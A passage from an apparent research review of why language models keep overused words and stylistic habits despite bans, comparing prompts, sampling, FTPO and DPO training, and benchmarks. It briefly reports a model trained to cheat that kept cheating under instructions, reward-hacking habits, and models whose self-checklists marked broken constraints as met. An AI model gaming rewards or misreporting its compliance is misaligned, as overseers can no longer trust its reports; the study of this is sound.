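| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

This was a pilot study, and each rate came from only 12 texts. If the texts averaged 300 words, the essays would have contained about 20 uses of the pattern without the added line and six with it. The promotional result could easily be chance. Boggia also ran three tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and after a standard correction only the result for argument would remain significant.

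With the added line, the average rates came close to Boggia's rough estimates for human Italian writing, which are 14 per 10,000 words for oratory and 12 for argument. But none of the three models wrote at the human rate. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the pattern altogether, so all the remaining uses came from Haiku. If the three models wrote similar amounts, Haiku still used the pattern about 33 times per 10,000 words in oratory and 52 in argument, well above the human rate.

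Boggia's detector is also imprecise. In a check against hand-labelled Italian text, it missed about half of the real corrections, and the two people who labelled the text often disagreed about what counted as one. The added line listed mostly the same patterns that the detector counts, so a model that switched to a different way of correcting itself would appear to have followed the instruction. The detector's error rate could therefore differ with and without the line, whereas a constant rate would matter little when comparing a model with itself.

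### What OpenAI promised about em dashes

Commercial products provide weaker evidence because companies rarely publish how often their models obey a ban. OpenAI described its November 2025 change to how ChatGPT handles em dashes in two different ways.

According to heise's *Sam Altman*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a custom instruction against em dashes "finally works as desired", while an OpenAI post on Threads said only that ChatGPT was "better at not using em dashes". The second claim could be true even if ChatGPT still broke the rule, for example if an instruction that used to leave ten em dashes in a long reply now left one. Neither statement included a figure for how often ChatGPT follows the instruction.

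Gizmodo reported that users posted counterexamples after the announcement, which fits the weaker claim. These posts show that the instruction could still fail, but they can't give a failure rate because people are more likely to post an em dash that ChatGPT was supposed to avoid than a reply without any. A proper test would send the same prompts to the versions before and after the change, with and without the custom instruction.

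### The words that Anthropic's system prompts name

Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps, so outsiders can see which words the company has tried to suppress. Its *System Prompts* covers versions up to April 2026. Later prompts appear in *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). These later pages have non-English titles, but the prompts are in English.

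| Prompt | Date in 2026 | Words the model should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 18 January | none |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February | "genuinely", "honestly", "straightforward" |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | "genuinely", "honestly", "straightforward" |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | none |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | "genuinely", "honestly", "actually" |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | "genuinely", "honestly", "straightforward" |
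| Opus 5 | 9 November | the same three, plus stock phrases such as "worth noting" |

The Opus 5 prompt also discourages several sentence patterns, including asides between em dashes and "not X, but Y". The Fable 5.1 prompt explains that Claude should avoid the three words because it is honest by default and such words "come off as disingenuous".

When the ban disappeared in April, Willison (2026) guessed in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Opus 4.7 no longer had the habit. Six weeks later, a similar ban appeared in the prompt for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 may have kept the habit, or it may have returned with Opus 4.8. Anthropic could also have dropped the ban for another reason, such as shortening the prompt.

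In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (September 2026) called these words a common complaint about Claude's style. Druck's counts for Graphite suggest why Anthropic still needed the ban for Opus 5, which by default used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5. Because these counts measure default use, they don't show whether the ban works.

Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests reading a system prompt as a list of things the model did before the company told it to stop. This is a good guide to why a line is there, but it also implies that the line worked. A company may keep a line that only partly works because it takes little effort to keep, or keep one that it no longer needs.

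Users' complaints can't settle the matter either, because they may come from chats with a different prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, for current models the company publishes one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search use other versions, and the published prompts don't apply to the API, which developers use to run Claude in their own software.

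Developers can test this directly through the API, because it lets them supply their own system prompt. They could use the published Opus 5 prompt with and without the line about "genuinely", send the same few thousand questions each time, and count how often the word appears.

Such a test could also show whether other parts of the prompt undermine the ban. The Fable 5.1 prompt bans "genuinely" but also tells the model to acknowledge some bad experiences "proportionately and genuinely". The Opus 5 prompt discourages em dash asides but contains several em dashes. A model may pick up wording from these passages as well as from the rule.

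### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

The Taboo study directly tested the effect of reasoning before answering, which lets a model check a draft against the forbidden list. The improvement from 72.2% to 97.4% is large, but the repetition penalty makes it unclear how much of it came from reasoning. The study also tested reasoning on only one model, which OpenAI had trained to reason. Switching reasoning off may have hurt that model more than it would hurt one that normally answers straight away.

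**Model size.** In Boggia's experiment, the two larger models obeyed completely and the smallest did not. This supports the idea that size helps, but there were only three models, and they may differ in other ways. Size can't be the whole explanation, because in Taboo the 4-billion-parameter Gemma did better than the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss without reasoning, though that comparison isn't entirely fair because gpt-oss uses only some of its parameters for each token.

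A ban may succeed because the model was trained to follow other bans. The best evidence comes from Castricato and colleagues, whose 7B model responded to bans on new topics only after such training. OpenAI may have improved ChatGPT in a similar way, perhaps by rewarding answers that obeyed a ban on em dashes, but Altman didn't say in his statement what changed.

**The rule is easy to check.** "Don't use em dashes" is more precise than "write naturally", so it should be easier for a model to check while reasoning and for a developer to reward during training. But precision alone isn't enough, since users complained for a long time that ChatGPT broke this rule. Neither the Taboo study nor Boggia's experiment compared a precise rule with a vague one for the same habit.

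Many prompting guides recommend telling a model what to do, not only what to avoid. Boggia's added line did both, so we can't tell which part worked. The Taboo prompt offered no substitute words, yet Gemma still followed the rules 91.2% of the time. Stating an alternative therefore isn't always necessary, at least when the model can easily find one itself.

Positive examples can strongly affect a model's wording. The Fable 5.1 prompt contains a sample request for a birthday banner with a running blue hedgehog, and a reply that declines to draw Sonic and offers a skateboarding axolotl. When Willison sent the same request, the model opened with the sample reply almost word for word, including its em dash. This was only one test, and the effect could be much weaker on requests that don't match the example.

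Anthropic also seems to be moving away from bans in its coding tool, Claude Code. According to The Decoder, Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the company had cut the tool's system prompt by 80%. It now tries to steer Fable models through context instead of rules like "do not do this". Shihipar was describing the company's practice, not reporting an experiment, and the Fable 5.1 prompt for the chat apps still includes the ban on certain words.

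Taboo descriptions are very short, so the model has few chances to break the rules. In one of the blocking runs, they averaged about 19 words. When the prompt listed the forbidden words, about 7% of Gemma's descriptions contained a forbidden or related word. If those descriptions also averaged about 19 words and the rate per word stayed the same, about 86% of 500-word texts would contain one.

The real figure would probably be lower, because the forbidden words are less necessary in a long article than in a definition. Length is a likely reason for the high success rate, but its effect is untested because the 30-word limit stayed the same throughout.

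### Does it help to put a ban in the system prompt?

Putting a ban on a word in the system prompt instead of a user's message doesn't necessarily make it more effective. System prompts have priority over users' messages, but this priority is meant to settle conflicts between instructions. When a user is tired of "genuinely", the ban conflicts with the model's own habit of using the word, not with another instruction.

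The Taboo study put its list of forbidden words in the user's message and still got high success rates, so a ban can work well without a system prompt. A system prompt can also fail to override a strong habit. The model that Zhao and colleagues had trained to cheat kept cheating under a prompt that told it not to. OpenAI didn't publish a success rate for its goblin rule for Codex, so that rule isn't evidence either way.

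One useful test would be to put the same ban in the system prompt for half of the conversations and in the user's message for the other half, then compare how often the model used the word. Another would be to create a conflict, with a system prompt that forbids em dashes and a user who asks for them. Even if a model obeyed the system prompt every time in the second test, the ban in the first test could be no more effective in the system prompt than in the user's message.

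Many of the style rules in Anthropic's prompts are defaults that users can override. For example, the Opus 4.8 prompt forbids emoji unless the user asks for them or has just used one. It also tells the model to always obey requests to avoid bullet points. A model that uses emoji at a user's request is following the system prompt, so this doesn't count as a failure to prioritize the system prompt over the user.

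A ban's distance from the answer may matter more than its rank. A system prompt comes at the start of the conversation, and both Gamage's tests and the SEQUOR study found that models follow some instructions less reliably as more text comes after them. Anthropic's Opus 5 prompt describes a reminder that the company can add to the end of a user's message to help the model keep following its instructions in long conversations. A ban may work better there, close to the next answer, than thousands of words earlier.

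## What removes a habit when instructions do not, and what takes its place?

When instructions don't remove a habit, someone who runs or trains the model can alter its sampling, train it further, or select and rewrite its drafts. In experiments, these methods removed most uses of a listed word or pattern, and some removed all of them. But the model has to write something else instead, and it often starts to overuse another word or pattern.

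### Why blocking tokens damages the text

The simplest method is to block a token during sampling, for example by subtracting 100 from its logit. This works best when the overused word is a single token, which many rare words are not. *Antislop* gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as "cat" followed by "atonic". Blocking "cat" prevents "catatonic", but also every other word that begins with that token. Blocking a list of 8,000 words and phrases this way cut the quality of Gemma-3-12B's stories, as scored by GPT-5, from about 68 to 28 out of 100. The stories became repetitive and incoherent.

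Software could instead allow "cat" and block "atonic" when it comes next. But by then the model has already written "cat" and must finish the word, even if every remaining ending is bad. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability, so each of the four possible results has a probability of 25%. If AA is forbidden, the other three should rise to about 33% each. But software that blocks the second A only after the first has appeared turns every AA into AB, so AB rises to 50%. This would happen even if the model almost never wrote B after A.

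They also asked Mistral-7B, a small chat model, for short texts without a certain vowel. The instruction alone never produced an acceptable text. Blocking the letter led to misspellings such as "unches" for "inches", and sometimes to Cyrillic letters in place of Latin ones. Raters gave these texts 3.6 out of 5 for quality. When the software could go back several tokens and try different ones, the score rose to 4.5, close to the 4.7 for unrestricted text, but this took about four times as much computation.

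### The Antislop sampler

The Antislop sampler also goes back, and it can handle whole words, phrases and sentence patterns:

1. The model writes normally, while the software stores each token and the probabilities of the alternatives.
2. The software checks whether the text now contains anything on the list.
3. If it does, the software deletes the text back to the first token of the match.
4. It multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1.
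5. It discards any candidate that is much less probable than the best remaining one, draws a new token, and lets the model continue.

Because the sampler waits for the complete word, "cat" remains available everywhere except at the point where the model was about to write "catatonic".

The strength setting, $s$, allows a word when nothing else would fit. For example, if a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, "tapestry" might have a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "mural", 0.0005. Setting $s$ to 0.2 lowers the probability of "tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times that of "mural", so the software discards "mural" and keeps "tapestry". It then ignores the match, because otherwise it would keep returning to the same point forever.

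At full strength, the sampler removed every listed item, and GPT-5 rated the resulting stories slightly higher than the originals. At a strength of 0.4, it removed about 90% of the listed items from ordinary stories but still allowed a listed phrase when the prompt demanded it. The sampler also eliminated the "It's not X, it's Y" pattern from a small Qwen model's output.

The drawback is that the sampler slows generation. With 1,000 items on the list, it cut tokens per second by 69%, so a text took about 3 times as long to generate. With 8,000 items, the cut was 96%, and a text took about 25 times as long. The researchers regard these as worst cases, partly because few users need such long lists. The sampler also needs the model's token probabilities, which ordinary users of a chat app can't get.

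### Training the model to choose other words

The sampler repeats this work for every text, so the same researchers developed Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which changes the model permanently. FTPO trains the model on the places where the sampler went back. Each training example stops just before the unwanted word, as in "Once upon a time, Princess", and pairs one rejected token, such as "Elara", with several accepted ones, such as "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

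If $z_r$ is the logit of the rejected token and $z_c$ that of an accepted one, the penalty for that pair is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,m-(z_c-z_r)}\right)$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the accepted token should win. Training averages these penalties over the accepted tokens, but gives a token less weight as its lead approaches the margin. The default margin is 2. An accepted token that trails by 3 has a penalty of 5.0 and full weight, one that leads by 1 has a penalty of 1.3 and half weight, and one that leads by 2 has no weight at all. By then it is about 7.4 times as probable as "Elara", and training stops pushing.

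Two further penalties limit side effects. One grows with the square of any change to the logits of tokens that are neither accepted nor rejected. The other works the same way for the accepted and rejected tokens, but only applies to changes beyond a set size. Both apply to logits because probabilities must add up to 1. When "Elara" becomes less probable, other words automatically become more probable, and penalizing those changes would disturb logits that didn't need to change.

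These limits were essential. Effectively switching off the margin raised suppression from 85% to 98%, but the quality score fell from 68 to 20 and the model began to repeat single words. Removing the penalty on the accepted and rejected tokens cut the quality score to 40.

The table compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma-3-12B. Both methods used the same kind of single-token training examples, but DPO's examples had only one accepted token each. Lexical diversity measures how varied the vocabulary is, with the original model set at 100.

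| Method and length of list | Listed items removed | Writing quality | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 98 |
| FTPO, 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 82 |
| DPO, 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO never lowered quality by more than 1%. DPO lowered it by about 5 to 13 points according to these scores, although the paper's own summary puts the loss at 6 to 15. This is partly because DPO has no margin and keeps widening the gap between the two tokens. A higher $\beta$ limits this widening. With $\beta$ at 1.0 instead of 0.1 and a list of 1,000 items, DPO lost less than 1% in quality but removed only 75% of the listed items, compared with 94% for FTPO.

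The quality scores come only from GPT-5, since no human readers judged these texts. Results also varied between models. Llama-3.3-70B degraded easily, so the researchers trained only its output layer, and suppression reached just 66%.

### An adapter with adjustable strength

FTPO works best on habits with an identifiable first token. The "not X but Y" pattern can begin in many ways, so Boggia tried training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on whole passages. The training changed only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers can attach to a model or remove.

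The first attempt used DPO on 570 pairs of Italian passages, each with one passage that had the pattern and one that didn't. The adapter learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but the pattern rose from 60.3 to 68.9 uses per 10,000 words in new texts. The second attempt used supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain passages, and the pattern fell by about 98%, from 75.4 to 1.7.

The second adapter also had more examples and more parameters, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. The increase after DPO could be chance, since Boggia ran no significance test. But the failure is plausible, because DPO rewards only the difference between the probabilities of two answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that the preferred answer can become less probable during DPO, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. Supervised fine-tuning directly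 raises the probability of the plain passages.

Boggia then multiplied the adapter's contribution by a coefficient between 0 and 1. The table gives uses of the pattern per 10,000 words.

| Coefficient | Oratory | Promotional | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 64.5 | 68.5 | 51.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.3 | 96.0 | 38.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 32.7 | 37.5 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 7.7 | 12.3 |
| 1 (full) | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

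At a coefficient of 0.75, the rate for argument was 12.3, close to Boggia's estimate of 12 for human writing. Oratory would need a coefficient between 0.25 and 0.5 to reach its human rate of about 14, so no single setting suits every genre. Each figure comes from 12 texts. If those texts averaged 300 words, a rate of 12.3 corresponds to about four uses of the pattern, and one more or fewer would change the rate by nearly 3. The human figure for argument rests on a single author, Cesare Beccaria. Boggia's outputs looked coherent on inspection, but nobody measured whether the adapter changed what the texts meant.

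### Selecting and rewriting drafts

Two of Boggia's other pilot studies reduced the pattern without training the model. In the first, the model wrote six drafts and the software kept the one with the lowest rate of the pattern, which cut the average from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words. In the second, the model rewrote its draft in affirmative statements, and the count fell to zero in all three genres.

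Selecting among drafts works because some drafts avoid the pattern even when the habit is strong. If 20% of drafts avoid it, the chance that at least one of six does is $1 - 0.8^6$, or about 74%. If only 1% avoid it, the chance is about 6%, so selection works poorly for a habit that appears in nearly every draft.

The same detector selected the drafts and scored the result. Since it misses about half of the real corrections, selection may partly favour drafts whose corrections it fails to detect. The rewriting result has a similar weakness, because a rewrite can replace a pattern the detector detects with one it doesn't.

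### What replaced the banned names

Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured such replacements directly, using character names in fiction. They chose names because software can count them easily and can replace one without rewriting the sentence.

The researchers tested 20 models, counting text, image-reading and reasoning versions separately, and generated 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each model received five pictograms, as an image or a list of words, and had to include them in a story in the given order. The researchers compared eight strategies, with roughly 200 stories for each model and strategy.

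Their main measure is the probability that two characters picked at random from those stories have the same name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ named characters, this is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The sum has two parts, one for known favourites, which made up at least 2% of the model's names before any intervention, and one for all other names. A remedy that only replaces one favourite with another lowers the first part and raises the second, whereas a count of banned names would not include the replacement.

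Telling the model to avoid clichéd names had no clear effect, and repetition rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models. Listing the model's 20 most common names and banning them worked much better. In a third strategy, a reviewing model checked names against a running count and flagged names for revision. The fourth strategy in the table is the strictest version of "speculative naming", a method the researchers designed.

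| Strategy | Shared name, known favourites | Shared name, other names | Characters with the most common name | Real names in English stories | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.0% | 0.2% | 20.9% | 52% | 1× |
| Ban on top 20 names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 7.9% | 20% | 1.3× |
| Reviewing model | 0.2% | 0.8% | 5.0% | 38% | 2.8× |
| Speculative naming | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 44% | 3.3× |

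Under the ban, Gemma 3 27B replaced "Tiber", the name it had given to 68 characters, with "Hemlock", which it gave to 44. Qwen 3.6 replaced "Elara" (74 characters) with "Zog" (30). Ministral 3 14B used "Elias" 30 times before the ban and "Veyra" 42 times after it. "Zephyr" became one of the three most common names in the output of models from several companies. The share of names that appear in official registers fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German, because the models invented more names.

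Banning common names reduced repetition in the tests by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, although they say that banlists merely displace it, which they call the balloon effect. The chance that two characters share a name fell from about 7.2% to 1.6%, and new favourites brought back less than a fifth of the repetition that the ban removed. This measure gives most weight to very common names, but the combined share of the top five names also fell by half, from 45.5% to 22.7%. For most models, the ban made names more varied but stranger.

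Llama 3.3 70B was the exception. Without the ban, it named characters in only 12% of its stories, but with the ban it used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times. Repetition nearly tripled, perhaps because the list of forbidden names prompted the model to name its characters.

### How speculative naming spreads the choices

In speculative naming, the model writes the story with placeholders for the characters, then uses verbalized sampling to propose five sets of names, each with a probability. Software scores each name by its share of the model's names before the experiment or in the current run, whichever is higher. The strict version takes the most probable set in which every name scores below 2%. If no set qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest total score. It then fills in the names and updates the count.

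A softer version draws set $i$ with a probability proportional to

$$\hat{p}_i\, e^{-\lambda s_i}$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the stated probability, $s_i$ the set's total score, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose one set has a stated probability of 60% and a score of 0.2, and another has 40% and a score of 0. With $\lambda$ at 10, the second set wins about 83% of the time.

The placeholders and the request for several sets cut repetition by 89% without the count, and adding the count raised the reduction to 95%. The count helps because a request for variety alone contains no record of earlier output. Without the count, "Elara" remained Qwen 3.5's most common name through a run of 209 stories. With it, "Elara" soon disappeared, and the next most common name, "Kaelen", stayed at 4% to 6%.

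Even with this method, some first names still repeated but were paired with different surnames. About 40% of its names had two parts, compared with 3% to 5% originally, and the main measure treats "Kaelen Voss" and "Kaelen Thorne" as different. When only first names were compared, the chance of a match was 1.00%, barely below the reviewing model's 1.08%. In a small blind test, three readers preferred the names from speculative naming in six of the eight comparisons that weren't ties, which could easily be chance.

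More varied names also don't make stories more varied. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that telling models what to avoid, or changing the temperature, did little to make their plots less alike. Deleting the source of a plot from the training data might help. Hamilton and Mimno found that 88.3% of stories by current models contained at least one of 11 typical words, but only 3,053 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data did. A developer could easily remove those stories, though another harmless character might then replace the lighthouse keeper.

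### Why probability goes to the next favourite

When software blocks a word during sampling, the remaining words keep their relative probabilities. Suppose a model names a princess "Elara" with a probability of 60%, "Elias" with 30%, and two other names with 5% each. With "Elara" blocked, the two other names rise to 12.5% each and "Elias" rises to 75%, which makes it more likely than "Elara" was.

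Training can concentrate the choices further. If a training step of size $\eta$ lowers the log probability of a rejected token $r$, and the logits can move freely, they change by

$$\Delta z_r = -\eta(1-p_r), \qquad \Delta z_i = \eta\,p_i \quad \text{for every other token } i$$

The most likely alternative therefore gains the most probability. With an unrealistically large step of 4, "Elara" falls to 10% and "Elias" rises to 80%, while the other two names stay at about 5% each. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it is strongest when the rejected output was already unlikely. Continuing to train against a word the model has almost stopped using can therefore do more harm than good.

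FTPO counteracts squeezing by raising several alternatives at once and stopping at the margin, which seems to help. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that an FTPO version of Gemma 3 27B had a 4.4% chance of a repeated name, compared with 9.1% for the ordinary version. "Elara" dropped out of its three most common names, but "Tiber" still led with 47 uses and "Flora" joined the list. FTPO also halved the concentration of the model's most common English sentence openings, but its most common Spanish opening stayed the same.

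"Veyra" wasn't among Ministral's 20 most common names before the ban, yet under the ban it became more common than "Elias" had been. Neither kind of redistribution fully explains this. The list of forbidden names must itself have made the model more likely to choose "Veyra", probably by suggesting that ordinary names were unwelcome.

Penalising habits through a reward model can also lead to new ones taking their place. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models to write counselling replies and stories. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end of training nearly every story contained the word "galactic". For counselling, they identified 20 such habits and retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs in which the better answer had none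 of them. The next chat model developed mostly different habits. OpenAI could remove the reward behind its models' goblin habit because it had identified that reward, but a general reward model may favour many habits that nobody has noticed yet.

Baldo and colleagues had more success with penalties that changed during training. Every five steps, another model read 32 recent answers, looked for habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could add one to a list. A judge then subtracted half a point from an answer's reward for each listed habit it contained. After training, answers contained fewer than two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four without the penalties. Like the running count of names, this method can respond to a replacement habit once it becomes common.

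### Why the target should be the human rate

People sometimes need the words and patterns that models overuse. Boggia argues, for example, that "not X but Y" can make an argument clearer by correcting a real misunderstanding. A model that never used the pattern would lose that option, and the pattern's absence could become a new sign of machine writing, as with the em dashes that Claude Opus 5.5 hardly uses.

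A smaller reduction also shifts less probability to other wording. If a model uses a pattern at twice the human rate, reducing it to the human rate shifts half as much probability as removing it entirely.

The same percentage cut can be too weak for one habit and too strong for another. If training cut both habits by 90%, "shimmered" in Gemma's stories would fall from 2,882 times the human rate to 288 times, while "It's not X, it's Y" would fall from 6.3 times to 0.63 times, which is below the human rate.

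To move a word from probability $p$ to a human rate of $h$ at a typical opening, its logit needs to fall by

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{h}{1-h}$$

If a model uses a word in 6% of openings and people use it in 2%, the difference in log-odds is 1.14. FTPO requires every accepted word to lead the rejected word by the same margin, regardless of how often people use the rejected word.

Developers also need to recount the whole vocabulary after each change, because a suppression rate covers only the items on the list. The *Antislop* software can search for new habits after the first round of bans, but its published settings for the 2,000-item list don't allow it to add new words or phrases. Somewhat reassuringly, the FTPO model's most overused words and phrases resembled those of human authors more closely than any other tested model's did.

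Nobody has yet established how often a model should reuse a character's name. "Leo" accounted for 16.6% of characters in the French stories but only 0.7% of French births in 2020, so the models clearly overused it. But birth records don't show how often novelists reuse a name, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues acknowledge that their strict method repeats names less often than human fiction does.

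## What does this show about the limits of instruction following?

When a model uses a forbidden word, it may have misunderstood the ban, failed to apply it while writing, or applied it too weakly to overcome a habit. These failures need different remedies, but they look the same to a user. Misunderstanding is the least likely explanation for bans on words and punctuation, but it is harder to tell whether the model failed to apply the ban or applied it too weakly.

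### Telling the failures apart

A model that misunderstood "Do not use em dashes" would use about as many with the instruction as without it. Freeburg tested four models that used many em dashes. Banning Markdown reduced the number of em dashes, and explicitly banning em dashes reduced it further. Even GPT-4.1, which didn't fully obey, had evidently connected the instruction with the right punctuation mark. Rana also argues that a general failure to understand can't explain why bans fail.

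A more direct test would show the model finished drafts and ask which ones break the rule. Some of the drafts would have to follow the rule, because a model that apologises whenever a user complains may seem to recognise its mistakes but might apologise just as readily for a draft without any.

Researchers could separate the other two failures by counting violations in each answer, since an average per thousand words can't distinguish them. Suppose a ban cuts the average from ten em dashes per answer to two. If the ban works perfectly in 80% of answers and has no effect in the rest, most answers contain none and a few contain about ten. If it makes every em dash less likely by the same amount, most answers contain one to three, and only about 14% contain none.

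Rana's main result is also ambiguous. Bans failed more often on words that the model was already likely to use, which suggests that the instruction was too weak to overcome a strong habit. But a similar pattern would appear if the ban had no effect on 45% of prompts, whatever the word, and always worked on the rest. It would then fail about 14% of the time on words with a baseline probability of 30%, 23% at 50%, and 43% at 95%. Rana measured 14%, 21% and 44% in the corresponding ranges. Only the range from 60% to 80% fits poorly, with 22% measured and about 32% predicted. Rana's measurements inside the model favour the weak-instruction explanation, because when the ban failed, the push against the word was still present but the push towards it was stronger.

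A model that breaks a rule on one task tends to break it again when it retries that task, so the failures are not random slips. Vasileva had three models attempt the same tasks five times each and counted a task as solved if any attempt obeyed every rule. The extra attempts raised the share of tasks solved by only about two-fifths as much as they would have if failures were independent, even though the five texts a model wrote for a task were nearly always different.

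Coding agents show a similar split. Programmers often leave standing instructions for these agents in a file, and *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked whether the agents' saved changes to the code followed them. The agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. An instruction that applied only once could only count as always or never followed, but the split remained when the researchers excluded instructions with little evidence. Some of the instructions that agents always followed may have described what they would have done anyway.

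### Do models notice their own violations?

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with fixed constraints, such as limits on resources. The user then pressed for changes over several turns, for example by asking for a more novel proposal or one more component. When asked to restate the constraints and forbidden moves, the models were 97.3% accurate. Yet when Claude Opus 4.6 judged the final proposals, the share that stretched or broke at least one constraint ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

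Restating a rule is weak evidence of understanding, because the brief was still in the conversation and the models could copy it. The checklists at the end of the proposals are more revealing. They covered 229 of the constraints that the judge considered stretched or broken, but the models marked 223 of these as met and flagged no violations.

Many of these cases were borderline, but the judge doesn't seem to have been too strict. Human raters found problems with 61 of the 486 constraints that they and the judge both checked, while the judge found problems with 26.

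Other studies also found that models gain little from checking their own work, although a forbidden word should be much easier to find than an overspent budget. In *RefineBench* (2025), a test with 1,000 problems, most models barely improved over five rounds of revision without feedback but improved a lot with it. When Vasileva asked models to check and revise their answers, the share of answers that obeyed every rule rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude 4.7 Opus.

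In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models did not have to find their own errors. Each model received a program's exact list of the rules its draft broke and could revise up to eight times. One group of tasks required a set number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited sentence length. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 100% of these tasks and Claude Opus 5 completed 99.2%, including those they got right the first time. Qwen3 1.7B, a very small model, completed 26.5%.

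Across all 19 models, 71% of the failures on these tasks ended with the model returning the same draft three times in a row, despite having an exact description of the error. For the strongest models, though, a simple word search that sends each violation back for correction should be enough to enforce most bans.

### From IFEval to harder tests

The standard test of instruction following used to be IFEval, from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023). It contains 25 types of rule that a short program can check, including a ban on listed words. Some models with only 2 billion parameters now score above 80%, so the test no longer separates the leading models.

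In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues suspected that developers had trained their models too narrowly on those 25 types. They wrote 58 new ones for a test called IFBench, and leading models such as GPT-4.1 scored below 50%. Scores have since risen quickly, and the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page is 83.3%, for Grok 4.3.

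Newer tests combine rules. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) places up to three rules from IFBench at different points in a conversation, then checks whether the last answer obeys them all. It includes only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts, so every task was possible.

| Test | Rules to obey at once | Best model | Tasks with every rule obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
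| IFBench | 1 or 2 | Grok 4.3 | 83.3% |
| ComplexIF | 1 to 3, over 4 to 10 turns | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4% |
| Vasileva's test | 1 to 12 | GPT-5.5 | 64.2% |

The percentages aren't comparable, because the rules differ in difficulty and each test covers different models. Newer models may also do better. Xu and colleagues, for example, tested Claude Opus 4.6 but not Opus 5.

On ComplexIF, the average success rate fell from 33.4% with one rule to 12.5% with three. Models obeyed each rule about as often with three rules as with one, so most of the drop came from having more rules to break. They also obeyed early rules as often as recent ones. This seems to conflict with the decline Canaverde and colleagues found, but their conversations lasted 50 turns, while ComplexIF's lasted at most ten. In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.5 dropped below 50% at seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or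 fewer.

Many of these rules are much harder than a ban on a word. One requires a keyword at an exact position in the text. Results for bans alone are better, though inconsistent:

- Vasileva's models obeyed a ban on one word 98% of the time when it was the only rule, and 90% of the time across all tasks. They obeyed a ban on a letter only about half the time.
- In Kruthof's study, prohibitions were the type of constraint that models broke least. The judge found problems with 2.5% of them, compared with 19.8% of limits on resources.
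- Coding agents followed prohibitions less often than direct instructions in two of the four set-ups in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026).

Wording may explain some of the disagreement. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) compared several ways of phrasing rules that a program could check by counting. One phrasing with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with a positive phrasing, but another with "avoid" hardly lowered it. Moving the target word towards the end of a positive instruction lowered compliance by 18.2 points. Negation alone therefore can't account for the difference.

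### Why high scores and persistent habits can coexist

A model can do well on these tests and still annoy its users. This is partly because users ban words the model overuses, while test writers usually ban words without first checking how often the model would have used them.

Users read many answers, so they will eventually see even a rare violation, and they will probably remember it better than the answers that followed the instruction. Many users never ban any words, so they see how often the model uses these words by default, which tests of instruction following don't measure.

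### Can training outweigh an instruction?

Verbal habits may show that training can instil tendencies that a plain instruction doesn't fully override. If so, this would matter for any behaviour that a company controls through a prompt. Castricato and colleagues' chatbot for applicants to British universities is a realistic example, and even GPT-4 sometimes broke the ban it was given.

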